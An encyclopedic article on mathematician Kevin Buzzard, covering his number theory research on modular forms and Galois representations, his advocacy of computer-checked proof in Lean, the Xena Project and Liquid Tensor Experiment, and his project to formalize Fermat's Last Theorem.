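# Kevin Buzzard: from number theory to computer-checked proof

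## Training and research in number theory, 1987 to 2017

Kevin Buzzard is a British mathematician and a professor of pure mathematics at Imperial College London. Other mathematicians know him for his work in algebraic number theory, which studies whole numbers through polynomial equations and the symmetries of their solutions, and for his work on computer-checked proof. He published in number theory from the mid-1990s, and since 2017 he has argued that mathematicians should write proofs a computer can check. On his staff page, Imperial College London's *Professor Kevin Buzzard*, he gives number theory as his background and formal proof verification as his current work. He now combines the two as leader of the Langlands Lab, which aims to produce new number theory with computer-checked proofs. The lab is funded by the grant described in Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish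 new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026).

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical definition, statement or proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that a person or machine has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof must include even the steps that a mathematician writing for a journal might skip as clear. In theory a person could do the checking by hand, but there are so many steps that mathematicians use a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and which checks every step. Buzzard uses and promotes Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Lean's users share a library of formalized mathematics called mathlib.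 Human reviewers vet additions to it, and Buzzard is one of its maintainers.

### Elliptic curves, modular forms and Galois representations

An elliptic curve is a smooth curve given by an equation in which y² equals a cubic in x, such as y² = x³ − x. Points on the curve can be added. The line through two points P and Q meets the curve in a third point, and P + Q is the reflection of that point in the x-axis.

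A modular form is a highly symmetric function f of a complex number z with positive imaginary part. In the simplest case the symmetry is

f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = (cz + d)ᵏ f(z)

for all whole numbers a, b, c, d with ad − bc = 1, together with a condition on how fast f may grow. The number k is the weight. If the equation holds only when c is a multiple of N, then f has level N. Taking a = b = d = 1 and c = 0 gives f(z + 1) = f(z), so one can write f as a power series in q = e^(2πiz), and the coefficients of that series carry information about whole numbers. The standard example is Δ, of weight 12 and level 1:

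Δ = q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴… = q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1472q⁴ + …

A Galois representation uses matrices to describe the symmetries of the solutions of polynomial equations. A symmetry here is a permutation of all the roots of polynomials with rational coefficients that respects addition and multiplication, such as swapping i with −i throughout. An elliptic curve with rational coefficients gives a Galois representation for each prime ℓ. Points on the curve can be added, with a point at infinity serving as zero, and ℓ² of them give zero when ℓ copies are added together. Each symmetry permutes these ℓ² points in a way that respects addition, so it can be described by a 2 × 2 matrix with entries modulo ℓ. Pierre Deligne proved that modular forms in a well-behaved class, which includes Δ, also give Galois representations.

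The Langlands program, which Robert Langlands began in 1967, is a collection of conjectures and theorems linking Galois representations to modular forms and their generalizations, the automorphic representations. One part states that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has the same Galois representations as some modular form of weight 2.

### From Cambridge to Imperial

Buzzard won a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1986 and a gold with a perfect score in 1987, then studied at Trinity College, Cambridge. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Buzzard, 2012), he came first in his year in the B.A. in 1990 and first in pure mathematics in the one-year advanced course that followed. He did his doctorate under Richard Taylor, a number theorist who had been a student of Andrew Wiles at Princeton.

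In June 1993 Wiles came to Cambridge to give three lectures titled "Modular Forms, Elliptic Curves and Galois Representations". He had announced nothing in advance, but rumours had spread, and two hundred people came, according to his biography for the Abel Prize (2016). Buzzard, in the second year of his doctorate, attended the first lecture and could not follow it. Wiles ended the series by writing up Fermat's Last Theorem as his conclusion. The theorem, which Pierre de Fermat had claimed in the margin of a book in the seventeenth century, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

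According to Wiles's account for the Shaw Prize, his colleague Nick Katz pointed out a first problem in the proof, which led Wiles to find an error in one part of the argument at the end of the summer. Wiles then had to find another way to prove that part, with help first from Katz and then from Taylor. The fix came in September 1994, and Wiles and Taylor wrote part of the final version together. Buzzard had his oral examination nine months later, so he was learning the subject from Taylor while Taylor and Wiles were repairing the proof.

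Buzzard's thesis, *The Levels of Modular Representations*, dates from 1995, though Cambridge awarded the degree in 1996. He already held a junior research fellowship at Trinity. He spent the autumn of 1995 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the next year and a half at Berkeley, then returned to Trinity in August 1997. In October 1998 he gave up the fellowship for a full-time lectureship at Imperial. Twenty years later he wrote in *Professor Kevin Buzzard, Professor of Pure Mathematics, Mathematics* that he had "never looked back". Imperial made him reader in 2002 and professor in 2004. He founded the London Number Theory Seminar in 1998 and was twice a visiting professor at Harvard.

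### Levels and weight one

Modular forms of different levels can give the same Galois representation modulo ℓ. The thesis and the papers that grew out of it concern which levels are possible for a given representation that comes from a modular form. Jean-Pierre Serre predicted the smallest possible level in 1987. In 1990 Ken Ribet proved that one can remove unnecessary primes from the level, a process called level lowering, in the case that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. Buzzard took up the difficult case ℓ = 2 in a paper of 2000. The London Mathematical Society gave him a Whitehead Prize in 2002, and the citation in its *Newsletter* (2002) listed first his "basically complete description" of the possible levels.

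With Taylor he worked on modular forms of weight 1. Unlike the Galois representations of other modular forms, theirs involve only finitely many matrices, with complex entries. Emil Artin attached to each representation of this kind a function of a complex variable, its L-function, and in the 1920s he conjectured that, one trivial case aside, the function extends to the whole complex plane without becoming infinite anywhere. A two-dimensional representation satisfies the conjecture if it comes from a modular form of weight 1. By the early 1980s Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had settled the cases with the symmetry of a tetrahedron or an octahedron. Their method requires breaking the symmetry group into commutative pieces, which is impossible for the 60 rotations of an icosahedron.

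*Companion forms and weight one forms*, which Buzzard and Taylor published in 1999, gave a test for when a representation comes from a modular form of weight 1. The representation has p-adic entries (numbers that count as close when their difference is divisible by a high power of a prime p), and Buzzard and Taylor assumed that its reduction modulo p comes from a modular form. Under further conditions at p, the representation produces two p-adic modular forms, the companions, each defined on only part of the space where a true modular form is defined. Buzzard and Taylor extended the two and glued them together into one true modular form of weight 1.

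In 2001 the pair, with Mark Dickinson and Nicholas Shepherd-Barron, used this theorem in "On icosahedral Artin representations". They proved Artin's conjecture for infinitely many icosahedral representations, those that are "odd" (a condition on how complex conjugation acts) and satisfy certain restrictions at small primes. Buzzard and William Stein added eight examples in 2002 by a different method that used a lot of computer calculation. Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger's 2009 proof of Serre's conjecture implies all the remaining odd two-dimensional cases.

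### Slopes

For a modular form in the well-behaved class above, scaled so that its series begins with q, the slope at a prime p is the exponent of the highest power of p that divides the coefficient of q^p. In Δ the coefficient of q² is −24 = −3·2³, so the slope of Δ at 2 is 3. At level 1, five other weights have exactly one cusp form (a form whose series has no constant term), up to scaling. One can work out the slopes of these forms by hand.

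| Weight | Coefficient of q² | Factorization | Slope at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (Δ) | −24 | −3·2³ | 3 |
| 16 | 216 | 27·2³ | 3 |
| 18 | −528 | −33·2⁴ | 4 |
| 20 | 456 | 57·2³ | 3 |
| 22 | −288 | −9·2⁵ | 5 |
| 26 | −48 | −3·2⁴ | 4 |

Weight 24 has two forms, whose coefficients of q² are 540 ± 12√144169. These are not whole numbers. The power of 2 dividing them is still defined, but its exponent could be a fraction, just as √2 has slope ½. The sum of the two coefficients is 1080, which 2³ divides exactly, and 2¹⁰ exactly divides their product. So the slopes add up to 10 and the smaller is 3, which means they are 3 and 7, both whole numbers.

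Slopes matter because they govern how modular forms fit into p-adic families. In 1998 Robert Coleman and Barry Mazur constructed the eigencurve, a geometric object along which the weight and coefficients of a modular form vary together p-adically. The other three achievements in the Whitehead citation are in the same area. Buzzard had found a criterion, in terms of Galois representations, for extending a p-adic modular form to a classical one, had shown that short elementary arguments could "de-mystify" the Coleman–Mazur theory, and had shown how to compute slopes.

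He then generalized the construction of the eigencurve. "Eigenvarieties" (2007) isolates the axioms it depends on, so that others can start from different automorphic forms and construct higher-dimensional analogues. The paper won him the Senior Berwick Prize, which the London Mathematical Society (2008) gives for an outstanding piece of research in its own publications. Meanwhile, he and his student Lloyd Kilford described the outer edge of the 2-adic eigencurve, where it separates into evenly spaced rings. He and Frank Calegari also published a counterexample to a conjecture of Fernando Gouvêa and Mazur, who had proposed an exact rule for how close two weights must be, p-adically, to have equally many forms of a given slope. Coleman and Daqing Wan proved weaker versions of the rule.

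Buzzard published his own slope conjectures in "Questions about slopes of modular forms" (2005). They concern a level N and a prime p that does not divide it. An odd p is regular if every cusp form of level N and weight at most p + 1 has slope 0 (the definition for p = 2 is slightly different). Buzzard gave an algorithm that takes the slopes in low weights and produces a list of slopes for each higher weight in turn. He conjectured that these lists are correct for regular p. The algorithm produces only whole numbers, so the conjecture implies that fractional slopes never occur for regular p. He checked the conjecture for p = 2 and N = 1 in every weight up to 2048.

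In 2005 Toby Gee, who had finished a doctorate under Buzzard the year before, suggested a strategy that the two describe in *Slopes of modular forms* (2015). Every modular form gives a representation of a smaller Galois group, that of the p-adic numbers, and this representation determines the slope. If every slope allowed by these local representations came from a modular form, the question about whole numbers would become purely local. Buzzard and Gee wrote two papers, in 2009 and 2013, computing local representations of small slope, and had hoped they would lead to a proof of the local conjecture, but they did not. The strategy also needs the representation modulo p to be irreducible, meaning that it does not break into smaller pieces. Otherwise, local and global slopes can differ. At level 1, for example, every cusp form has slope at least 3 at the prime 2, yet local representations of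 slope 1 exist. One comes from the only cusp form of weight 6 and level 3, whose coefficient of q² is −6.

John Bergdall and Robert Pollack made progress with a different approach in *Slopes of modular forms and the ghost conjecture* (2016). They constructed an explicit power series, the ghost series, using little more than the dimensions of spaces of modular forms, and conjectured that it determines the slopes in the regular case. In *Slopes of modular forms and the ghost conjecture (unabridged version)* (2016), they compared the series with Buzzard's algorithm and thought it possible that someone with enough patience could prove that the two always agree, even for primes that are not regular. But they found it "completely obscure", from the ghost series alone, why regular slopes should be whole numbers. They thought the likely way to a proof was to show that their conjecture implies Buzzard's.

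In 2023 Ruochuan Liu, Nha Xuan Truong, Liang Xiao and Bin Zhao proved a version of the ghost conjecture for a large class of representations. *Slopes of modular forms and the Ghost conjecture* (2025) uses their results to prove a variant of Buzzard's conjecture. The variant covers only the modular forms that reduce to a fixed Galois representation modulo p. An algorithm computes the whole sequence of their slopes from its first few entries. The 2023 theorem requires p to be at least 11, so this proof does not cover p = 2, the prime used in the table and in Buzzard's check up to weight 2048.

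### Conjectures with Diamond, Jarvis and Gee

Two of Buzzard's most influential papers consist largely of conjectures. Serre had conjectured that every odd irreducible two-dimensional representation modulo ℓ over the rational numbers comes from a modular form, and had given a recipe for the form's lowest level and weight. Buzzard, Fred Diamond and Frazer Jarvis asked what the recipe should be over a totally real field, a larger number system such as the numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. A modular form over such a field has several weights, one for each way of placing the field inside the real numbers, so "lowest weight" no longer has an obvious meaning. In a 2010 paper they replaced the single number with a finite set of weights, which they predicted from the behaviour of the representation at the primes above ℓ. Gee, Tong Liu and David Savitt later proved this prediction for odd ℓ,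 for representations that come from a modular form and meet a standard technical condition. Whether every representation of the right kind comes from a modular form is a separate and harder problem.

The paper with Gee, "The conjectural connections between automorphic representations and Galois representations", came out of a Durham symposium in 2011. Buzzard and Gee asked which automorphic representations should have a Galois representation attached, and into what group of matrices it should go. For an elliptic curve over the rational numbers, the usual recipe, read literally, can require matrices of determinant 1, but the matrices that come from the curve have a different determinant, and rescaling cannot fix this. Buzzard and Gee separated two notions of "algebraic" that earlier authors had tended to conflate, enlarged the target group to allow the curve's determinant, and stated a conjecture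 for a very general class of groups. They offered evidence and consistency checks for the conjecture but did not claim a general proof.

The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Kevin Mark Buzzard* lists 17 doctoral students, of whom Gee is the best known. Gee is now also a professor at Imperial, and the London Mathematical Society's *LMS Prize Winners 2026* (2026) records that he won the Fröhlich Prize for his work on Galois representations and Serre's weight conjecture. James Newton, who finished in 2011, won a Whitehead Prize for work on the Langlands program that includes a celebrated joint theorem with Jack Thorne. David Loeffler and Christian Johansson also stayed in the field and have supervised doctoral students. Daniel Snaith, who wrote a thesis on p-adic modular forms in 2005, became better known as the musician Caribou.

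Buzzard used computers in this research long before he used Lean. In 2001 he won a £4,953 grant to buy one for his calculations, and he posted the programs behind the slope conjectures alongside the paper. He used computers to calculate examples, while people still checked the proofs. He later told an audience, in *Where is mathematics going?*, that by 2017 he had become "disillusioned" with the way mathematicians did research, and he started looking to computer science for a remedy.

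## Why Buzzard turned to computer-checked proof, and what the Xena Project did

Buzzard came to proof assistants partly through teaching. He described how it happened in *The future of mathematics?* (Buzzard, 2019), a talk at Microsoft Research. In about 2015 he tried to learn the programming language Haskell and failed. A year later Imperial gave him its introductory course on proof to teach. In June 2017 he came across an online question about the odd order theorem, a deep result on finite groups that a team had formalized in the proof assistant Coq, and he spent two weeks playing with Coq. Then he saw a lecture by Thomas Hales.

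In 1998, Hales and Samuel Ferguson had proved the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. The referees eventually gave up trying to check the proof's computer calculations, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it without their full certification. Hales responded by organizing a formal proof, which took 22 authors about twelve years and over half a million lines of code. In July 2017, at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, he proposed a database of the main results of the leading journals, stated in formal language without their proofs.

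A formal statement is far easier to write than a formal proof, but someone must first define every object it mentions. Computer scientists had done most of the formalizing up to then, working with fairly elementary objects such as prime numbers, planar graphs and finite groups. Hales argued that mathematicians would have to join in. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Buzzard called the talk "the turning point". He chose Lean because of Hales, and stayed with it because he thought no other system was ready to handle all of mathematics.

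### Results "known to the experts"

The introductory course taught students that a proof is a chain of deductions from axioms. In his January 2020 Pittsburgh talk, *The future of mathematics?* (Buzzard, 2020), Buzzard said that researchers instead define a proof as something "the elders in our community have accepted as correct". He said referees are supposed to convince themselves that a paper's methods are strong enough to prove its results, and asked what happens if the methods are strong enough but the authors aren't.

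He had examples of errors in leading journals. The *Annals* had published two papers of which the experts now believed only one, and as far as he knew it had retracted neither. An important 2015 paper in *Inventiones* relied on a false lemma. Groups of mathematicians met to study that paper in 2016, but the article pointing out the mistake appeared only in 2019.

Most of his examples, though, were of proofs that nobody had finished writing down. Experts announced the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, in 1983. They later found a gap, and filling it took a paper of more than a thousand pages. A complete account was planned in twelve volumes, of which eight had appeared by 2018. Of the three people leading the work, one had died and the others were in their seventies.

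Another case came from his own field, where his former student Gee and three co-authors had announced a theorem on abelian surfaces, the two-dimensional analogues of elliptic curves, in a 285-page paper. The proof relied on a book by James Arthur, which relied on four further works by Arthur that had not appeared. When Buzzard asked Arthur about them, none was ready. As for whether he, as an expert, was supposed to believe the theorem, Buzzard said, "I personally genuinely don't know any more."

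He had met the problem as a student. In 1995, after Wiles and Taylor had repaired the gap in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard pointed out to Taylor that the proof still used work by Benedict Gross that was known to be incomplete. Gross's work involved two groups that mathematicians treat as the same because their elements match in a natural way, and he had assumed that certain operations on the two groups also matched. Taylor replied that he knew another argument that avoided Gross's work.

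Buzzard thought there was a 99.9 percent chance that the *p*-adic part of the Langlands program would never be useful. If his work was neither useful nor certain to be correct, it was "surely a waste of time", so he decided to stop looking for new theorems and check known ones on a computer. Elizabeth Weil's profile in *New York* magazine, "The Happiest Mathematician in the World" (2026), also discusses these concerns. According to a Chinese account of it, 凤凰网's *拥抱AI后，他是世界上最快乐的数学家* (2026), Buzzard compared useless mathematics that might also be wrong to filling in a sudoku grid and throwing it away. He also compared modern Langlands proofs to a game of telephone, since each runs to a hundred pages or more and cites a dozen others just as long.

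The examples show that an outsider often cannot tell from the published record whether a theorem has a complete proof. This is a narrower claim than the title of his January 2019 talk in Cambridge, *Pure Mathematics in Crisis* (Buzzard, 2019), suggests. The examples do not show that many important theorems are false, and Buzzard did not think they were. He believed the experts on finite simple groups. He told the Microsoft audience that some of the "great castles" of mathematics might turn out to be "built on sand", but he thought this unlikely.

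### The case against

His colleagues at Imperial were mostly unmoved. They asked whether the software could tell them anything new, and in 2019 he had to answer "Not yet". Many also saw no need for formal proof, because expert judgement had worked for centuries.

That system does correct itself, if slowly. Taylor had his alternative argument ready when Buzzard raised the problem with Gross's work. In 2024 Hiraku Atobe and five co-authors supplied the arguments missing from Arthur's book. After that, the book's main theorem depended on one other unproved result. In *Proof in the Time of Machines* (2023), the number theorist Granville describes how researchers build on a library of papers and unwritten knowledge that they hope is correct "or at least correctable". On that view, a mistake in a paper matters little as long as the people who use the result can repair it. In *Accepted proofs* (2023),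 Granville also asks whether mathematicians can ever accept a proof without relying on mathematical culture, however good the checking system is. Someone still has to judge whether the formal definitions are the intended ones.

Buzzard replied in Pittsburgh that you have to be "in with the in crowd" to know which papers to believe. In later slides he added that the experts who hold the missing knowledge "will die". Historians had told him that mathematics had been in this state for at least a century, and he asked whether that made it acceptable.

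Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, objects to the aim itself. He has proved major theorems in the Langlands program with Taylor, so he knows the literature that worried Buzzard. In *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* (2021), he asked whether machine verification would soon become obligatory, as some colleagues were "already cheerfully predicting". In his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, he argued that pure mathematicians value their subject because it "provides a kind of understanding". Filippo Nuccio, a Lean user, protested that Harris could not speak for all mathematicians, and Harris conceded the point in the newsletter's *Replies to my fan mail*.

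An essay in Boston Review gives the fullest version of the argument from understanding. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with a computer in 1976, nobody seriously doubted the calculations, but critics such as Frank Bonsall objected that a proof should give "our own personal understanding", which is impossible if part of it is hidden in a machine. The Russian mathematician Yuri Manin held that a good proof is one "that makes us wiser". The essay concludes that proof checkers can guarantee that a deduction is valid but do not make anyone wiser on their own.

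Buzzard had seen an example of this. In 2020 Mario Carneiro, one of mathlib's first maintainers, used a program to translate a formal proof of the prime number theorem into Lean. The result was tens of thousands of lines from which a human reader could learn only that the theorem was true. But Buzzard also pointed to cases where writing a formal proof improved the mathematics. When Georges Gonthier formalized the four colour theorem in Coq, he found a way to avoid using a difficult theorem about curves in the plane. One of Buzzard's students said he had not understood equivalence relations until he formalized them.

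The objection that formal proof takes too much work was harder to answer. The odd order theorem had taken 15 people six years, with about five lines of code for each line of text. In 2019 Buzzard estimated that a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take ten years and $100 million, and said that "no proper mathematician would care". In March 2026, *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* still described the promise of formal mathematics as largely unrealized, because so few people who use mathematics ever work in a formal logic. Buzzard responded by starting with definitions and statements, as Hales had suggested, and by having each project add to a shared library so that the next would take less work. AI has since changed the estimates of how long formalization takes. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates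 that people would need 132,800 hours to formalize a 166-page paper whose proof OpenAI verified in Lean in 17 hours.

### Thursday evenings and the Natural Number Game

Since professors were hard to recruit, Buzzard started with undergraduates. He founded the Xena Project in 2017 as a blog and a student club. Some accounts give 2013, the year work on Lean began. The club met on Thursday evenings in a computer room at Imperial, where Buzzard taught the students Lean and they tried to use it on the mathematics they were learning. A crowd came in the first week of October 2017 but soon left, "when we realised nobody knew what they were doing". Two students stayed, Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau, and both became better at Lean than Buzzard.

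Buzzard could get stuck even on first-year exercises in Lean. One was to decide whether every real number *x* with *x*² − 3*x* + 2 = 0 must equal 1. The answer is no, because *x* = 2 also works. To show this in Lean, Buzzard had to prove that 2² − 3×2 + 2 = 0 and that 2 ≠ 1 in the real numbers, and he did not know how. A few weeks later, computer scientists wrote a tactic, a command that assembles many small logical steps, to prove such statements.

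In the summer of 2018 Imperial paid for a project in which Buzzard and 20 undergraduates formalized parts of their curriculum. By September 2019 twelve of his students had written code that went into mathlib. The students formalized results including the fundamental theorem of algebra and quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about square numbers that Gauss was the first to prove. They complained mainly that the documentation was poor and that installing Lean on Windows required the command line.

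The Natural Number Game, which Buzzard wrote with Mohammad Pedramfar in 2019, avoided the installation problem by running in a web browser. The player starts with zero, the operation of adding one, the principle of induction and the rules that define addition. In each level the player proves a theorem, such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, and can then use it in later levels. The Xena Project home page recommends that new students try the game first.

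Buzzard also teaches a course for final-year students, for which he wrote an online handbook, *Formalising Mathematics* (Buzzard, 2023). Students learn to use Lean to write mathematics they already know, in areas such as group theory, topology and analysis. He thinks undergraduates should learn to use proof assistants because they can find out at once whether a proof is right. But he has warned that weak students cannot be expected to learn Lean while keeping up with an ordinary course. Imperial gave him its President's Medal for Teaching Innovation in 2020, according to the Simons Foundation's *Kevin Buzzard*.

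### From the Imperial degree to mathlib

The Xena Project's main goal was to get mathematicians, especially undergraduates, to use proof assistants. It also aimed to formalize the main results of every pure mathematics course in the Imperial degree. Buzzard's students put their work into mathlib rather than a library of their own, so that other people could extend it. For example, Hughes, Lau and another undergraduate began formalizing a standard course on Galois theory, the study of symmetries among the roots of polynomials. Three doctoral students at Berkeley took over this work and proved the theory's best-known result, that no general formula in radicals solves equations of degree five.

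The builders of mathlib prefer to prove each theorem in the most general useful form, so they developed calculus in many variables first and deduced the one-variable case from it. Buzzard wrote in 2021 that they had not designed the library for teaching or readability. By then it covered number theory and commutative algebra to master's level, but its complex analysis and representation theory fell just short of final-year bachelor's level. Lean's users now keep a public list of the undergraduate mathematics in the library, which has replaced Imperial's syllabus as the measure of progress.

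Other people created Lean and mathlib. Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, began Lean in 2013 and was its principal developer. The developers split mathlib off from Lean in 2017, and its first maintainers were Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, who wrote much of the early topology. Patrick Massot, Kim Morrison, Sébastien Gouëzel and many others developed other areas, and by 2021 the library had more than 200 contributors. Buzzard, who had "very little programming experience" when he joined, contributed some commutative algebra. He mattered more as a recruiter of students who wrote code and of research mathematicians who noticed the students' work.

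### Schemes, perfectoid spaces and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

Three projects tested whether Lean could handle the mathematics Buzzard's colleagues cared about. Within a few months of Hales's lecture, he and a group of Imperial undergraduates were formalizing schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. A scheme is a space glued together from pieces that each come from a ring (a system of numbers or functions that one can add and multiply). Hughes, Lau, Amelia Livingston and Ramon Fernández Mir worked on the formalization with Buzzard, and Morrison joined later.

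Their first version ran into the same difficulty Buzzard had noticed in Gross's work. Inverting *f* in a ring and then *g* gives a ring that mathematicians treat as identical to the one they get by inverting the product *fg*. In Lean the two are different objects, and a theorem about one did not apply to the other. The team had to describe such rings by their properties instead of by their construction. Buzzard was shocked to learn afterwards that nobody had formalized schemes in any proof assistant before. The project showed that undergraduates could do it. It found no errors in the literature, but it did show how much mathematicians leave out when they call two things the same.

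Perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze had invented for use in *p*-adic geometry, were a more fashionable target. People in the field expected him to win a Fields Medal for them in 2018. Buzzard and Massot, a topologist, independently had the idea of formalizing them in late 2017, and Johan Commelin, an arithmetic geometer, joined them the next year. Formalizing the definition took eight months and about 16,000 lines of code.

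A definition can take that much work because parts of it depend on theorems. A perfectoid space is made of pieces of a certain kind, and Lean accepts the definition only after someone has proved that the pieces are spaces of the right type. The team constructed only one example, the empty space, and could not yet formalize any of Scholze's serious theorems. Buzzard called the project partly "a public relations stunt". It brought him invitations from mathematics departments across Europe, and it added most of the contents of a standard treatise on topology to mathlib. The project showed that Lean could express current research, but did not test whether Lean could check proofs from that research.

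Scholze provided that test himself. With Dustin Clausen he was developing condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces with objects that behave better in algebra. At the end of 2020 he asked Buzzard whether the study group at Imperial had gone through the proof of one theorem in detail. It had not, and other mathematicians had told Scholze the same. In his view the whole theory rested on this theorem, but he suspected that only he and Clausen had read the proof carefully, and that this might still be true after refereeing. That December he published a challenge on Buzzard's blog to formalize the proof. The project became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

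Commelin led the work. Massot helped him write a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits a proof into small steps, each linked to its formal version. Buzzard was on the team, which grew to more than ten people. Within six months they had formalized the technical result the theorem depends on, and they finished formalizing the theorem itself in July 2022.

The proof was correct. Scholze reported in June 2021 that one point about norms, which measure size, had briefly worried him. He thought an informal check would probably have missed it, but it needed only very minor changes. Commelin also simplified the argument and removed its dependence on an earlier result by other mathematicians, and Scholze told Buzzard that he now understood better what made the proof work. This partly answers Harris, since the work produced understanding as well as certainty. It is a weaker answer to the objection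 that formalization takes too much work, because a team with unusual expertise, and with the proof's author available to answer questions, needed a year and a half for one theorem.

### The Congress lecture

Buzzard gave a plenary lecture, "The rise of formalism in mathematics", at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2022. In his paper for the Congress, he took the Liquid Tensor Experiment as substantial evidence that people could now formalize any pure mathematics, given time. He also withdrew his original argument that proof assistants were needed because the literature contained errors, writing that it "does not stand up to much scrutiny". Experts know which results to trust, and they can repair many of the mistakes. Proof assistants also cannot resolve the worst cases. For example, most number theorists did not accept Shinichi Mochizuki's published proof of the ABC conjecture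 because they thought one step lacked detail, and nobody could formalize that step without the details.

This was too generous to his critics in one respect, because formalization had already caught an error that a journal's referees had missed. In 2017 Gouëzel was formalizing a 2013 paper when he found an inequality the wrong way round. He and the original author published a new argument, which Gouëzel had checked completely by computer.

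He argued instead from what mathematicians could do with a large formal library. They could search it for a theorem by meaning, and programs could use it to prove routine lemmas or find counterexamples. Readers could expand any step of a paper down to the axioms. He compared the change to the digitization of music. He also predicted that no computer working alone would solve an open problem of mainstream interest within ten years, and promised to eat his hat if one did. AI systems proved him wrong in less than five.

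Buzzard later returned to the older argument. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, which he wrote with nine co-authors (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues), warns that the difference between proof in theory and proof in practice endangers the status of mathematics as an exact science. For a lecture in 2025, he described mathematical knowledge as "mostly correct" but with "plenty of errors (some serious)". His example of where this leads was the dispute over the ABC conjecture, which he had used four years earlier to show what proof assistants could not fix.

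## Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem: Buzzard's project and Anthropic's proof

In 2023 Buzzard won a grant to start formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, is paying about £1 million over five years. The funding began in October 2024 and, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, runs until September 2029.

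Buzzard promised to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, rather than to give a complete proof. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, a talk in Exeter, Buzzard (2026) explained that the proof fills 2,000 to 3,000 pages, including everything it relies on, while a typical formalization project in 2023 covered a few hundred at most. The reduction is roughly like formalizing the papers of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles, about 150 pages, while taking their references for granted. He also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib and to create a dynamic document through which people could explore the modern proof.

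Hardly anyone doubted the theorem. Buzzard wanted to test what Lean could do, define the objects of the Langlands program in it, and make the proof interactive. Part of him also wanted to check that everything was in order, though he told the Exeter audience not to take that reason too seriously.

### The classical proof

Every whole number n greater than 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime, and a solution with exponent n gives a solution with any exponent that divides n. Fermat dealt with exponent 4 and Euler with exponent 3. So suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, where a, b and c have no common factor. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey, with help from Serre, proposed studying the elliptic curve

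y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The cubic has roots 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. Up to sign, the differences between them are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, so all three are p-th powers. The curve's discriminant is 16 times the product of the squares of these differences, or 16(abc)²ᵖ. A change of coordinates removes some factors of 2 and leaves (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, whose prime factors are the primes modulo which the curve degenerates. Every odd prime therefore divides the discriminant to a power that is a multiple of p, so the curve's Galois representation modulo p behaves at each odd prime almost as if the curve did not degenerate there.

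Barry Mazur's theorem from the 1970s then shows that this representation is irreducible. The theorem implies that an elliptic curve with rational coefficients has at most 16 rational points of finite order. The three roots give the Frey curve three rational points of order 2, which together with zero form a group of four. If the representation broke into smaller pieces, the Frey curve or a close relative would also have a rational point of order p. That curve would then have at least 4p rational points of finite order, which is more than 16 because p is at least 5.

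Next, Wiles and Taylor show that the curve is modular, meaning that its Galois representations come from a modular form. Wiles started from the representation modulo 3. Up to scaling, the invertible 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3 form the rotation group of an octahedron, so the theorem of Langlands and Tunnell implies that the representation comes from a modular form if it is irreducible. The next step, modularity lifting, goes from matrices modulo 3 to matrices with 3-adic entries. Wiles compared a ring R, which describes all the 3-adic representations of a suitable type that reduce to the given one modulo 3, with a ring T, which describes those that come from modular forms. He and Taylor proved that R = T, so the curve's own 3-adic representation must come from a modular form.

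If the representation modulo 3 does not meet the irreducibility condition this argument needs, Wiles switches to 5. He finds a second elliptic curve that has the same representation modulo 5 as the first and a suitable one modulo 3. The argument above shows that the second curve is modular, so the shared representation modulo 5 comes from a modular form. Lifting from 5 then shows that the first curve is modular too.

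The modular form of the Frey curve has weight 2, and its level is the product of the primes dividing abc. Ribet's theorem lets us remove every odd prime from the level, because the representation is irreducible and their exponents in the discriminant are multiples of p. This leaves a cusp form of weight 2 and level 2 with the same representation modulo p. But the lowest level with a cusp form of weight 2 is 11, so no such form exists, and neither does the assumed solution.

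### Buzzard's route

Buzzard is formalizing a different proof. Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem* credits Taylor with constructing it, taking account of Buzzard's comments on what would be easy or hard in Lean. The strategy goes back to Khare and Wintenberger's work on Serre's conjecture. Both proofs start with the Frey curve and Mazur's theorem, which Buzzard planned to assume because it dates from the 1970s.

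After that, the argument no longer uses the curve. The Lean *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* calls a representation "hardly ramified" if it behaves as well as the Frey curve's does, with nothing unusual happening at primes other than 2 and p, and very little at those two. Its goal is to prove that no irreducible representation of this kind exists modulo any prime p ≥ 5, whether or not it comes from an elliptic curve.

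The argument needs three claims. First, an irreducible hardly ramified representation modulo p is the reduction of a hardly ramified one with p-adic entries. Second, this p-adic representation belongs to a family with a member for every prime, and the traces of corresponding matrices agree throughout the family. Third, the 3-adic member of the family is reducible, with trace 1 + q at every prime q > 3. Together, these claims imply that the original representation has the same traces modulo p, so it must be reducible, which contradicts Mazur's theorem.

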